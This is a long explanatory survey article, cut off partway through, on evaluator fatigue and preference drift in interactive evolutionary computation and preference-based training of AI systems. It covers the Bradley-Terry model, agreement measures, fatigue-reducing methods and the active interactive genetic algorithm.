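# Evaluator fatigue and preference drift in long human-in-the-loop optimization of AI behavior

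## How human judgments steer an optimizer, and how judges change

Human-in-the-loop optimization is a family of methods for improving a computer system's outputs when nobody can write a formula for what counts as good. A person, the evaluator, judges the outputs, and the system uses those judgments to produce new outputs. Designers have used these methods to evolve images, melodies and hearing-aid settings, and engineers have used them to teach simulated robots to move and to train the language models behind chatbots. The work may take an afternoon or several months, during which the evaluator can get tired, bored or choosier.

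A session is one continuous sitting of judging, and a campaign is a series of sessions over days or months. Evaluator fatigue is a loss of care, attention or willingness to judge, caused by judging for a long time. Preference drift is a change over time in what the evaluator prefers, so that they would answer the same comparison differently even after careful thought. Both matter because the evaluator's judgments are usually the optimizer's only information about the goal. If those judgments change, the optimization target changes too, even if nobody intended it.

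### The loop

The system produces candidates, and the evaluator judges them. The system then uses these judgments, through a selection rule or a statistical model, to produce new candidates for the evaluator to judge. There are two main ways to build this loop.

Evolutionary search is one way for human judgments to steer an optimizer. For example, a program might draw pictures from lists of numbers for color, angle and curvature, starting with a population of perhaps twenty random lists. In ordinary evolutionary computation, a formula gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. The program then mixes the numbers of the high scorers and alters a few at random to make the next twenty. One round of judging and breeding is a generation. In interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), a person's judgment replaces the formula. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey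 of about 250 papers, describes rating scales of any length, down to two levels, where the evaluator just picks which candidates may breed. Screen space limits how many pictures a person can compare at once, memory limits how many sounds, and fatigue usually ends the search after ten or twenty generations.

The other way is learning from preferences, which grew out of reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. This training changes the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions or prompts to answers. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that rewarding every action by hand rarely works because people find it hard to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and training needs far more feedback than they can supply. So the evaluator sees two video clips or two answers and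 says which is better, and a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, learns to predict those choices. Training then adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The adjusted policy's new behavior supplies new pairs to compare, and the cycle repeats. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same cycle for language models, where the reward model is itself a language model and fresh human feedback on the updated system can refine it.

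*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a more direct variant, in which the evaluator watches an agent act and praises, criticizes or advises it on the spot. This feedback always arrives a little after the action it concerns, so an evaluator who slows down during a session could credit the wrong action even if their opinions hadn't changed.

### From choices to scores

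To turn choices into scores, most preference-trained systems use the Bradley-Terry model. If candidate A has score a and candidate B has score b, the probability that the evaluator prefers A, in the form that *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For this gap of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the evaluator picks A about 73 times in a hundred such comparisons. With a gap of 3, the figure is about 95, and with no gap it is 50. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Fitting a reward model reverses the calculation by starting with observed choices and finding scores that make them likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences and stresses that the result is a proxy learned from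 comparisons, not an absolute measure.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions built into the formula: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and the comparisons are independent, with no effects from the individual evaluator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines what this means for evaluators. The random part of their judgment has to follow the same distribution for every pair, so an evaluator's 900th judgment must be exactly as noisy as the first, which may not hold if the evaluator is tired.

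Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, relaxed the assumption in order to test training methods on simulated evaluators with human-like faults. They multiply the scores by a consistency parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))

At β = 0 the evaluator picks at random, and as β grows, the chance of picking the higher-scoring candidate approaches 100%. If fatigue lowers β from 1 to 0.5 while the gap stays at 1, the chance of picking A drops from 73% to 62%. A fully alert evaluator would also pick A 62% of the time if the gap were only half a point. Because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product, it is impossible to determine from the choices alone whether the evaluator is less alert or the candidates' scores are closer.

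### Five reasons why the answers change

The simplest effect of fatigue is more random answers, which can arise in two ways. The evaluator may stop noticing small differences, which lowers β, or may still notice them but occasionally press the wrong button, which Lee and colleagues model separately as a fixed probability of flipping the answer. The difference shows on very unequal pairs. At a gap of 10, an evaluator with β at 0.5 still answers correctly 99% of the time, while one who presses the wrong button on every tenth comparison is right only 90% of the time, no matter how large the gap.

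A tired evaluator may also fall back on a default answer. Survey researchers call quick, good-enough responding satisficing; Kaufmann and colleagues mention "straightlining," the habit of choosing the same option whatever is on the screen. Such answers can look orderly. Their effect on the optimizer depends on where the interface places the candidates. If it places them left or right at random, a habit of clicking left mostly adds noise. If the older candidate is always on the left, the same habit consistently biases the optimizer against change.

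An evaluator's criteria can also change while they are still paying attention. Takagi pictures the evaluator as holding a target in mind and rating each output by its distance from that target. Both the measured distance and the target itself can fluctuate. Someone breeding car designs may start out wanting a sporty shape and end up wanting a roomy one, even though they rate every design carefully and sincerely. Criteria drift is the special case in which seeing the outputs leads the evaluator to add a criterion or interpret an old one differently. Treating the later ratings as errors would be a mistake, because they may well be a better statement of what the person wants.

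As evaluators tire, they slow down, skip pairs or quit. Skipping can also have causes other than boredom. The simulated evaluators in B-Pref skip a pair when neither clip meets a minimum standard, and answer "equal" when the two scores nearly tie. A rise in skipping may therefore reflect bad candidates, and a rise in ties may reflect uniformly good ones. When several people judge and the impatient ones quit, later judgments reflect the preferences of the more patient people who remain.

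The fifth cause lies in the candidates, which become harder to compare as they improve. Later generations descend from the same few parents, and a trained policy concentrates on the kind of answer that has scored well, so the differences shrink and even a rested evaluator's choices become close to random. This may do no harm. Takagi points out that outputs a person cannot tell apart count as psychologically the same, so the goal of an IEC search is an area rather than a point. Once every candidate lies inside that area, any of them will do and it makes sense to stop, whereas an evaluator who is merely tired needs a rest.

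A few deliberate checks distinguish these causes better than routine judgments do. The entries below follow from the definitions, but real evaluators will often show two or three patterns at once.

| Cause | An obvious early pair comes back late | The same pair comes back with sides swapped | A fresh evaluator judges the late pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random answers | More reversals, with no common direction | No lean toward either side | Answers more decisively |
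| Default answer | Often the same button as before | The button stays, so the chosen candidate changes | Shows no such habit |
| Changed criteria | Reversals that favor the same quality | The choice follows the candidate | May hold either standard |
| Fewer or no answers | Skips a pair that once got an answer | Skips it again | Answers most pairs |
| Harder comparisons | Same answer as before | The choice follows the candidate | Hesitates just as much |

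### Why the loop is worse than ordinary label noise

People who label a fixed set of photographs also get tired, but researchers can correct for this fairly easily. They can shuffle the photographs, so that tired labelers don't always see the same kind, and collect several labels for each. They can't shuffle an optimization loop, because the later candidates don't exist until the evaluator has judged the earlier ones. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this as a defining difference from most labeling work. The agent generates queries while it optimizes its current estimate of what people want, so the distribution of queries changes.

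So time, candidate quality and the evaluator's state change together. The evaluator starts out fresh but inexperienced, judging crude candidates that differ widely, and ends up tired but practiced, judging polished candidates that are similar. If the typical gap between candidates shrinks from 2 to 0.5 over a campaign while β stays at 1, the share of answers that favor the better candidate falls from 88% to 62%, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. A team that blamed fatigue for this drop would shorten its sessions and gain nothing. It is just as easy to miss real fatigue, because practice can improve an evaluator's judgments while tiredness worsens them, and the two effects may cancel in the averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise, labels that change over time and shifts in the policy's outputs as separate problems with separate remedies, but they tend to occur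 together in a running loop.

Some systems deliberately make judging harder. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains, the original method trains several reward predictors and asks people about the pairs on which the predictors disagree most. This reduces the number of labels needed, but those pairs are often close. The difficulty depends partly on how the system chooses questions. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which one rule for choosing informative questions gave people easier comparisons than another.

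A bad judgment also has lasting effects, which depend on the method. In plain IEC, a rating matters only through the parents it selects. One careless generation can eliminate the only candidates with a promising feature, and then only a lucky mutation can bring them back, however careful the later ratings are. Preference learning recovers from slips more easily because old comparisons usually stay in the data set, where later ones can outweigh them. Keeping old comparisons also makes it more vulnerable to drift, because those made under abandoned criteria still count. The fitted scores then become a compromise between two standards that the evaluator may never have held at the same time.

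Consistent errors in human judgments are worse than random ones, which partly cancel out. A consistent bias becomes part of the reward, and the agent earns that reward for any behavior that looks right to the evaluators. If tired evaluators start to favor longer answers, those answers score higher, the policy produces more of them, and the next session begins with a different set of candidates.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

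The usual check on human judgments is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often different evaluators give the same label. Raw percentages mislead when one label is very common, so researchers correct for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose two evaluators agree on 85% of items. If each uses "good" and "bad" equally often, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.70. If each calls 90% of items "good," chance would produce 82%, and kappa is only 0.17. As candidates improve during an optimization loop, "good" becomes the usual label, and kappa can fall even though the raw rate of agreement has not changed.

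Agreement between people shows whether they apply a scheme in the same way at a given time, but not whether the scheme is right. James adds that agreement can rise for bad reasons, for instance when time pressure pushes everyone toward the same superficial judgment. It also doesn't reveal a change that all the evaluators share. If a whole team grows stricter by the same amount, agreement stays high while the target moves. Much of IEC has a single evaluator, so agreement between people can't be measured there.

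Self-consistency, also called intra-annotator agreement, is how closely a person's answers match their own earlier answers to the same items. It is usually measured with hidden repeats, which are items shown again without notice. Kappa can be used here too, with the earlier and later answers in place of two people's. Self-consistency can reveal a change that agreement between people does not, but it doesn't show what caused the change. An evaluator who always clicks left will also look perfectly consistent unless the options swap sides when an item is repeated.

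The right benchmark for judges' agreement with their own earlier answers is well below 100%. King and Jenke (2026) estimate that about a quarter of people answer a repeated two-way survey question differently, even when nothing material has changed in between. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had sixteen crowd workers relabel texts after two weeks and found a similar rate of changed labels, though they chose texts that earlier labelers had disagreed about. Agreement is also lower on harder pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two independent answers to the same pair match 91% of the time when the options' scores differ by 3, but only 61% when they differ by 1. A fair test of fatigue therefore has to repeat the same pairs, or at least equally difficult ones, early and late.

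Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that agreement between people and each person's consistency over time might together identify why judgments vary. People who disagree with each other but not with themselves would hold stable, differing views. People who do both would be facing ambiguous items or working badly. People who agree with each other but change their own answers would be making shared errors or going through a common change of values. The scheme is sensible, but it failed its first test. When experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, the categories did not explain the agreement scores, and the experts often disagreed about the sorting. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason not to infer the cause from the two scores alone.

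The pattern of the changes may be more informative than their rate. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled them, then repeated the task weeks or months later. The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes. The divisions stayed much the same, but kappa for the labels was below 0.3 in every myth. In two of the myths, the later reading tended to begin the same label one step earlier or later, a regularity that a single consistency score would have hidden. The study covered only one reader and did not involve optimization.

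*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) reports a warning by Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard book on content analysis, that retesting can itself make people careless and, as they tire, lower their standards. It is also hard to choose how long to wait before a repeat, because a repeat after a few minutes may only test memory, while one after a month leaves time for a real change of mind. The two studies of timing that Abercrombie and colleagues found both report that inconsistency grows with the interval.

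## Interactive evolution and the limit of ten to twenty generations

The biologist Richard Dawkins started interactive evolution in 1986 with biomorphs, branching figures that a program draws from a few genes that set the number and angle of the branches. Dawkins chose the figures he liked, the program mutated their genes, and repeated rounds produced insect-like shapes. Other researchers soon tried the same method on jazz solos, hearing aids, portraits of suspects and blends of coffee.

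Researchers found that human evaluators tired long before the computer reached its limits. In a 2001 survey in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Takagi called fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem, and in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018), he still described it as a serious obstacle to practical use. The field had grown in the meantime. In *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018), Pei and Takagi counted 1,267 papers up to 2017, but no survey covered the whole subject again until *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (2024).

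### Why the search stops so early

Takagi's figure of ten to twenty generations is a rule of thumb from practice, and arithmetic makes it plausible. Judging twenty candidates in each of twenty generations takes 400 judgments, or a little over an hour at ten seconds each. An ordinary evolutionary search with 100 candidates and 100 generations, which is modest for a computer, would take 10,000 judgments, or about 28 hours at the same pace.

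Screen space and memory keep the population small too. Takagi considers sounds and films especially tiring, because the evaluator has to compare each one with a memory of the others. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a study of people ranking robot movements, limited each question to three movements to suit human working memory. Pilot participants still needed a way to refer back to movements they had already seen, and the final interface had a box for this.

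A small population makes the search slower and more dependent on luck. Suppose a tenth of the candidates share a useful feature, and the program draws as many parents as there are candidates, at random. The chance that none of the parents has the feature is about 12% with 20 candidates and less than one in a billion with 200. Real selection isn't random, but an evaluator who hasn't yet noticed the feature won't deliberately preserve it.

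Stopping early harms the result less than these figures suggest, because evolutionary search usually improves fastest in its first generations and the evaluator needs only a satisfactory result. A remedy for fatigue is therefore worth having if it helps within the first twenty generations, but some of the more sophisticated remedies don't help that early.

### Making each judgment easier

On a 100-level scale, an evaluator has to choose between 62 and 63 points for a picture, a difference nobody can see. Researchers therefore tried scales of five or seven levels, which significantly reduced fatigue in tests with people. Coarser scales also slow the search, because candidates of slightly different quality get the same rating. Simulations indicated that the slowdown became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human evaluator would have stopped. Coarser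 scales are one of the better-supported remedies for fatigue because researchers tested both the benefit and the drawback.

Another approach is to have the evaluator compare candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. A tournament among n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons, only one fewer than rating each candidate once, but each judgment is simpler. However, only the winner's place is reliable. If the second-best candidate meets the best in the first round, it is eliminated and gets the same score as the worst. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, describe a hearing-aid experiment in which people took about as many generations with pairs as with the usual method, but found the pairs easier to compare.

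Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, used paired comparisons without needing a ranking. In differential evolution, the program builds a rival for each candidate. It takes the difference between two other candidates' numbers, adds a scaled copy of that difference to a third candidate, and mixes the result with the original. The evaluator then compares the original with the rival, and the better one survives.

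Takagi and Pallez tested the method on simulated evaluators with populations of sixteen. It became significantly better than the alternatives after about the tenth generation on the simplest task, but only around the fortieth on the three harder ones, when few people would still be judging. Takagi and Pallez considered it obvious that comparing pairs helps tired evaluators and measured only the speed of the search, so the argument for using the method on harder tasks rests mainly on that untested benefit.

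Sounds need different solutions. In a series of experiments on speech processing, evaluators compared ways of treating a recording. Using the same recording for every candidate made the differences easy to hear but bored the evaluators. Randomly giving each candidate one of twenty recordings reduced boredom but made comparison harder. The best arrangement used one recording for all the candidates in a generation and changed it for the next.

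Marking the best candidate so far and letting people replay it at any time also helped, because they no longer had to remember it. But an interface with twenty play buttons, one for each sound, did worse than one that played the next sound as soon as the evaluator had rated the last. The burden of extra clicks and choices apparently outweighed the benefit of being able to compare all the sounds.

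### Judging fewer candidates

A program can also try to predict the evaluator's ratings. One early system scored 200 candidates by their distance from those the evaluator had already rated, then displayed only the ten most promising for the evaluator to judge. The distance measure was weak because it treated all features alike. In a drawing of a face, a small change to the eyebrows or mouth alters the expression far more than a change to the hair.

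A neural network could learn which features matter, but a short session supplies few examples and, as Pei and Takagi point out, may end before the model is ready. One solution is to start with models of earlier evaluators and use whichever best matches the current person's ratings. In small preliminary tests reported in Takagi (2008), *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, this approach looked worth trying for designing micromachines, where experts tend to agree, and for lighting a scene to fit a given mood, but not for logos, which depend on personal taste. Llorà and colleagues instead built a surrogate fitness from a graph of the evaluator's own choices.

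Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tried predicting evaluators' scores on a real engineering task, the design of a vibrating part for a micromachine. A system of four hand-written rules predicted the score correctly 77% of the time on average, which they equate to 51% less human effort. Four machine-learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, did well on validation tests but could not match this on data from the test users, because people scored the designs so differently. Good validation results can therefore be misleading when the next evaluator scores differently. The 51% figure measures effort saved rather than how tired the evaluators felt.

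Quiroz and colleagues' program keeps 100 candidates, shows nine, and asks the evaluator for one favorite. It then scores every other candidate by its similarity to that favorite, without any learning. They tested it on a problem with a known answer, in which each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones and a simulated evaluator prefers the string with the most ones. A random string has about 50 ones. After twenty picks from the nine highest-scoring candidates, the best string had 70 ones on average, almost the same as in an ordinary search where the evaluator rated ten candidates in each of twenty generations.

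Quiroz and colleagues call this a tenfold reduction in feedback, since twenty picks replace 200 ratings. But a person would still have to look at nine candidates before each pick, or 180 in all. If most of the tiring work is looking, the saving is closer to 10 percent. The bigger gain came from letting the program run for several generations between questions. With one question every five generations and still only twenty picks, the average rose to about 76. In *Reduced Human Fatigue Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Micromachine Design*, Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues gave people a similar supervisory role, with a conventional search doing most of the optimization between their judgments.

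*QUIVER* (2026) lets the program set how often it queries the evaluator. It models fatigue as a penalty on each demanding question that rises in proportion to the number already asked.

cost of the next question = starting cost × (1 + α × questions asked so far)

With α at 0, the program asked 159 questions of all kinds and achieved the best possible result. With α at 0.15, it asked 70 and fell 14% short of that result. The decline is fairly gentle, but these figures are averages of five simulated runs, and the spread between runs was larger than the average loss. The formula also penalizes late answers more heavily without making them worse, so it represents an evaluator who resents being asked but still answers carefully.

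Evaluators can also reduce the work themselves. In a program for composing a suspect's portrait, people could freeze a feature that already looked right, which stopped the program from altering the genes behind it. Each step took 30% longer because they had to think about separate features as well as the whole face, but they finished sooner and their portraits were significantly closer to the target face. The experiment is unusually convincing because it used real people and could compare their portraits with a correct answer.

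A related idea, which Takagi calls visualized IEC, is to plot the candidates on a two-dimensional map and let the person point to a promising spot. On mathematical test functions, a population of 20 with this help converged about as fast as a population of 100 to 1,000 without it.

Some designers narrow the choice before the session begins. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) restricts the search to one class of images so that the evaluator doesn't spend the first generations rejecting meaningless patterns. The website Picbreeder instead lets people continue from images that others have evolved. Both approaches save effort at the start but leave the evaluator less room to change their mind in later generations, as does freezing the mouth in the third generation.

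Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, describe a program that combines an engineer's opinions with numerical measures of software quality, partly to limit the effects of the engineer's fatigue and inconsistency. This is only possible when part of the goal can be written as a formula, which is rarely the case for a melody.

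### Faster searches that left people just as tired

Two experiments in Takagi's survey give reason to doubt that a faster search tires evaluators less. Much of this work relies on that assumption, and Takagi states it outright.

One program predicted how the evaluator would rate the candidates and displayed them in that order, so that similar ones were side by side and easier to compare. The predictions worked well in simulation, but researchers found no significant reduction in fatigue when people used the display. Another program fitted a smooth, single-peaked surface to the ratings so far and added the candidate at the peak to the next generation. This made the search converge faster on seven test functions, particularly in the early generations that matter most, but there was no significant reduction in fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

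Neither result proves that the methods are useless, because each may have missed a small benefit and the second covered only one task. One possible explanation is that people don't stop sooner when the search goes faster. If they sit through the same number of generations, they may end up with a better face but be just as tired. A simulation that measures only speed could not show whether the session became less tiring.

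### When unstable ratings matter

Takagi makes two claims about unstable judgment that seem to conflict. One is that evolutionary search tolerates it. Researchers measured how much people's ratings fluctuate, gave a simulated evaluator the same fluctuations, and saw little effect on the search. The other is that ratings are relative to the generation they come from. A picture rated 4 in the second generation may be much worse than one rated 4 in the twelfth, and this mismatch acts as noise for any model that learns to predict ratings.

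Both can be true because the two methods use ratings differently. Plain interactive evolution compares candidates only within a generation. If an evaluator gets used to better pictures and starts rating everything one point lower, the order within the generation stays the same, and if selection depends on that order, the same pictures breed. A predictor pools ratings from all generations, so it may receive the same picture once with a 4 and once with a 2, and no model can match both.

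Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, proposed a correction. The program copies a few candidates into the next generation, where the evaluator rates them again. It uses the average change in their ratings to measure how far the evaluator's scale has moved, then adjusts all the new ratings to cancel that shift. In an example from Takagi's 2008 paper, a candidate gets 3 points in one generation and 2 in the next, so the program adds 1 to every rating in the later generation. Small errors in the correction accumulate over time.

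Wang and Takagi tested this on simulated evaluators who used five levels and rated each generation relative to its own best and worst. The search was much faster with a predictor trained on corrected ratings than with one trained on raw ratings, especially in the first six generations. Training on recent ratings alone also worked better than training on all of them. The simulated evaluators' underlying preferences never changed, so changing taste can't explain this advantage. The advantage also shrank after the correction, which suggests that the shifting scale caused much of the trouble with old ratings.

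With real evaluators, the correction is risky because it assumes that the copied candidates are worth the same as before. If someone breeding car designs goes from wanting sporty ones to wanting roomy ones, a copied sports car may drop from 3 to 2, and the program then adds a point to every new design, as if the whole generation had improved. Several copies would help distinguish a change of taste from a shift in the scale. If only the scale has moved, they should all drop by about the same amount, while a change of taste should lower the sports cars and raise the vans. Averaging the changes hides this difference. Kamalian and colleagues count such changes of mind among the benefits of involving a person, who may discover interesting features that nobody had anticipated.

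Evolution's tolerance of noise also has limits. Quiroz and colleagues added random errors to their simulated evaluator's count of ones, so that it sometimes picked the second- or third-best string. The figures below are the average number of ones in the best string when the evaluator picked a string every fifth generation.

| Typical size of the error | The nine best candidates on screen | Nine random candidates on screen |
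|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

Small errors hardly matter with a random display, but they do considerable harm when the program shows only the candidates it currently ranks highest. Those nine candidates closely resemble the last pick, so a mistake leaves the evaluator with nothing better to choose next time. A varied display lets the evaluator recover, which is a good reason to keep some variety on the screen in sessions likely to tire people, even if the program already seems to predict their preferences well.

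These errors stayed the same size throughout and had no consistent direction. An evaluator who is getting tired would probably make more errors late in the session, and a steady change of taste would push the search in one direction. Pei and Takagi add that some evolutionary algorithms are more sensitive to noise than others and need a filter, so a result for one algorithm may not hold for another.

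### Nine people, 600 choices each

Most of this research uses simulated evaluators because comparing algorithms requires thousands of repeated judgments under identical conditions, which people can't provide. But a simulated evaluator shows fatigue only if someone programs it to, so even a small study of real people is valuable.

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, asked nine students to judge simulated soft-bodied creatures over twenty generations. Each student saw pairs of creatures, drawn as strips of four snapshots, and chose the one that moved more "adorably," "weirdly" or "solemnly." Each student made 600 choices, thirty per generation, and after each one described the feature that had mattered most. The method of Quiroz and colleagues would have required only twenty picks over the same twenty generations, so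 the number of generations is a poor measure of how hard a session is.

In questionnaires, the students tended to report more fatigue and less concentration afterward. Most felt burdened by the repetition, though they generally found the task interesting. They also tended to feel that the later creatures suited the word better, even though nobody had told them the creatures were evolving. "Solemnly" was harder to judge than "adorably," so the strain depended on the word as well as the number of choices.

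Miyazaki and colleagues had a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images as well as text, do the same job for fifty generations. On the pairs of the first generation, before evolution could separate the two populations, the model and the students agreed 43% of the time about "adorably," 56% about "solemnly" and 62% about "weirdly." With 90 pairs for each word, only the last figure is clearly different from chance. The final creatures were still similar in some ways. For "solemnly," both processes produced nearly square bodies, but the model's were often hollow, while the students preferred dense ones. Using a model instead of human evaluators removes the fatigue but somewhat changes what the creatures are selected for.

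For "adorably" and "weirdly," the students' populations appeared to converge more slowly and erratically than the model's. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that the students may have judged less consistently, but they had too few participants to be sure and did not test whether the students would make the same choices again. The students felt tired, but it is unclear whether that changed which creatures they chose.

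## An interactive genetic algorithm that learns the user's preferences

A program can also check whether people judge consistently by looking for contradictions among their choices, without asking the same question twice. Someone who makes hundreds of choices, as Miyazaki and colleagues' students did, will probably contradict themselves somewhere. *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) introduced the active interactive genetic algorithm, a search method whose records make this check possible. It is named after the genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search. Its main purpose is to save the evaluator work by learning what they like and searching for more of it between questions. *Methods and systems for interactive computing* (Goldberg, Llora and Sastry, 2011), a patent on the method, explains it in detail.

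### From choices to a ranking

The evaluator compares candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, either picking the better one or giving a third answer that covers "equal," "don't know" and "don't care." The program stores the results as a graph, with a point for each candidate and an arrow from each winner to the loser. If the evaluator gives the third answer, the program treats the two candidates as tied and gives each the other's arrows.

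Most candidates never meet, so the program has to work out a full ranking from a few comparisons. It does this by following the arrows:

score = number of candidates it beats − number of candidates that beat it

Both numbers include indirect wins. If A beats C and C beats D, then A also counts as beating D.

Suppose the evaluator compares four candidates and prefers A to B, C to D, and then A to C. A beats the other three, directly or indirectly, and scores 3. C beats D and loses to A, so it scores 0. B loses only to A and scores −1, while D loses to C and A and scores −2. The ranking is A, C, B, D.

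B's place in this ranking is a guess, because B has only been compared with A and may well be the second-best candidate. A later round can correct this. If the program pairs B with C and B wins, the scores become 3 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D.

### From the ranking to new candidates

The program next fits a surrogate fitness, a formula that predicts the rank of candidates the evaluator hasn't seen. Goldberg and colleagues want this formula to keep the evaluator's order and to extend beyond the candidates already judged. Predicting from the most similar rated candidates, as earlier systems did, can fail at both. Suppose three rated candidates are worth 40, 42 and 45, and the program averages them to estimate a new one whose true value is 41. The estimate is 42.3, so the new candidate wrongly ranks above the one worth 42. An average also can't exceed the best rating so far, so it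 can't show where to find better candidates.

Goldberg and colleagues use support vector regression instead. In its simplest form, this fits a straight-line relationship between a candidate's genes and its rank, ignoring errors smaller than a set margin. If candidates with more of some gene have ranked higher so far, the formula predicts that even more of it will be better. The slope doesn't need to be accurate, since any upward slope puts the candidates in the right order.

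A second genetic algorithm then searches for candidates that score well on this formula. For candidates made of zeros and ones, it stores only the probability that each position is a one, starting at 0.5. It generates two candidates from these probabilities and uses the formula to pick the better one. Wherever the two differ, it shifts the probability slightly toward the better candidate's digit, for example from 0.50 to 0.51 if that digit is a one. It can repeat this thousands of times without consulting the evaluator.

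Finally, the program generates new candidates from the resulting probabilities and enters them in another knockout with an equal number of old ones. It adds the new judgments to the graph and recalculates the ranking and the formula. The learned predictors of Kamalian and colleagues failed because people scored so differently. The formula avoids this problem because it comes from one person's choices, but the program has to learn each person's preferences from scratch.

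### Three to seven times fewer judgments

Goldberg and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of problem as Quiroz and colleagues, finding the string with the most ones. They used eight string lengths, from 4 to 32 digits. One person, who had no experience of interactive optimization and didn't know the underlying problem, did all the judging, ten times for each length. The method needed three to seven times fewer judgments than an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm.

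The comparison has a weakness because Goldberg and colleagues didn't run the ordinary algorithm, but calculated from theory how many judgments it would need. The problem also suits the method unusually well. Each additional 1 adds the same amount to a string's score wherever it appears, so a linear formula can rank the strings perfectly. In simulations, learning that formula took about two more rated strings than there were digits in a string. A drawing of a face, in which the right eyebrow depends on the mouth, needs a more complicated formula and probably more judgments.

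The knockout format makes the saving uneven because the number of candidates has to be a power of two. A problem with 16 digits uses 16 candidates, but one with 20 digits uses 32. More importantly for long sessions, the test problem had a fixed right answer, so the evaluator had no reason to change their mind. Goldberg and colleagues counted judgments but did not measure how tired the person felt.

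### Contradictions as cycles

If an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, and then C to A, the arrows lead from A back to A. This is a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three judgments. Goldberg and colleagues turn the number of candidates caught in cycles into a consistency score. With all candidates weighted equally, it comes to

consistency = 1 − (candidates in at least one cycle ÷ all candidates compared)

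In the earlier example, the evaluator had made four judgments: A over B, C over D, A over C and B over C. Suppose they now prefer D to B. Then B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Three of the four candidates are now in a cycle, so this one answer lowers the consistency score from 1 to 0.25.

The program can tell the evaluator about the contradiction, give the judgments less weight, or ask the evaluator or an expert to decide. It can also delete a judgment. Goldberg and colleagues usually delete the oldest one in the cycle, which here is C over D. The table shows the scores after deleting each of the three judgments.

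| Candidate | Delete the oldest (C over D) | Delete the middle one (B over C) | Delete the newest (D over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −3 |

Deleting the oldest judgment moves D from last place to a tie for first. This is a useful and very fast correction if the evaluator has changed their mind, but if they were tired and pressed the wrong button, the program has discarded a good judgment and promoted the worst candidate.

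Goldberg and colleagues present contradictions as a way to detect fatigue, but their rule of deleting the oldest judgment doesn't fit that purpose well. If the evaluator is tired, the newest judgment is the more suspect one. Deleting the oldest makes more sense if the evaluator's preferences have changed or their judgment has improved with practice.

The score can also miss inconsistency. A single knockout can't produce a cycle, because losers drop out and have no later wins that could complete one, so an evaluator who chose at random would still get a perfect score. Adding new candidates can raise the score without resolving any cycles. In the example, four new candidates outside the cycle would raise it from 0.25 to 0.625. And since the program recognizes a tie by arrows in both directions between two candidates, someone who prefers A to B and later B to A could appear to have called them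 equal.

### Tuning synthetic speech

The most useful test with real listeners came from speech synthesis. Some speech synthesizers join short pieces of recorded speech. They choose the pieces with a formula based on factors such as whether the pitch and length are right and how smoothly the pieces fit together. Someone has to weight these factors, and the best weights are those that produce the most natural-sounding speech.

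In *Ajuste Subjetivo de Pesos para Selección de Unidades*, Alías, Llorà and colleagues (2003) first tried an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm. Three experts compared pairs of synthetic versions of five sentences from a television documentary, with the original sentence as a reference. They found it hard to keep the same criterion throughout the test. For some sentences, the versions became almost impossible to tell apart after several rounds, and the work grew tedious without producing new information. The experts would reject a version for a small noise or a wrong sound in one word, even though the cause might be a labeling error in the recordings rather than the weights being adjusted.

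Goldberg and colleagues later examined the records of a similar experiment from *Perception-guided and phonetic clustering weight tuning based on diphone pairs* (Alias, Llora and colleagues, 2004) and repeated it with the active method. The listeners included novices and experts, and the test phrases were in Catalan.

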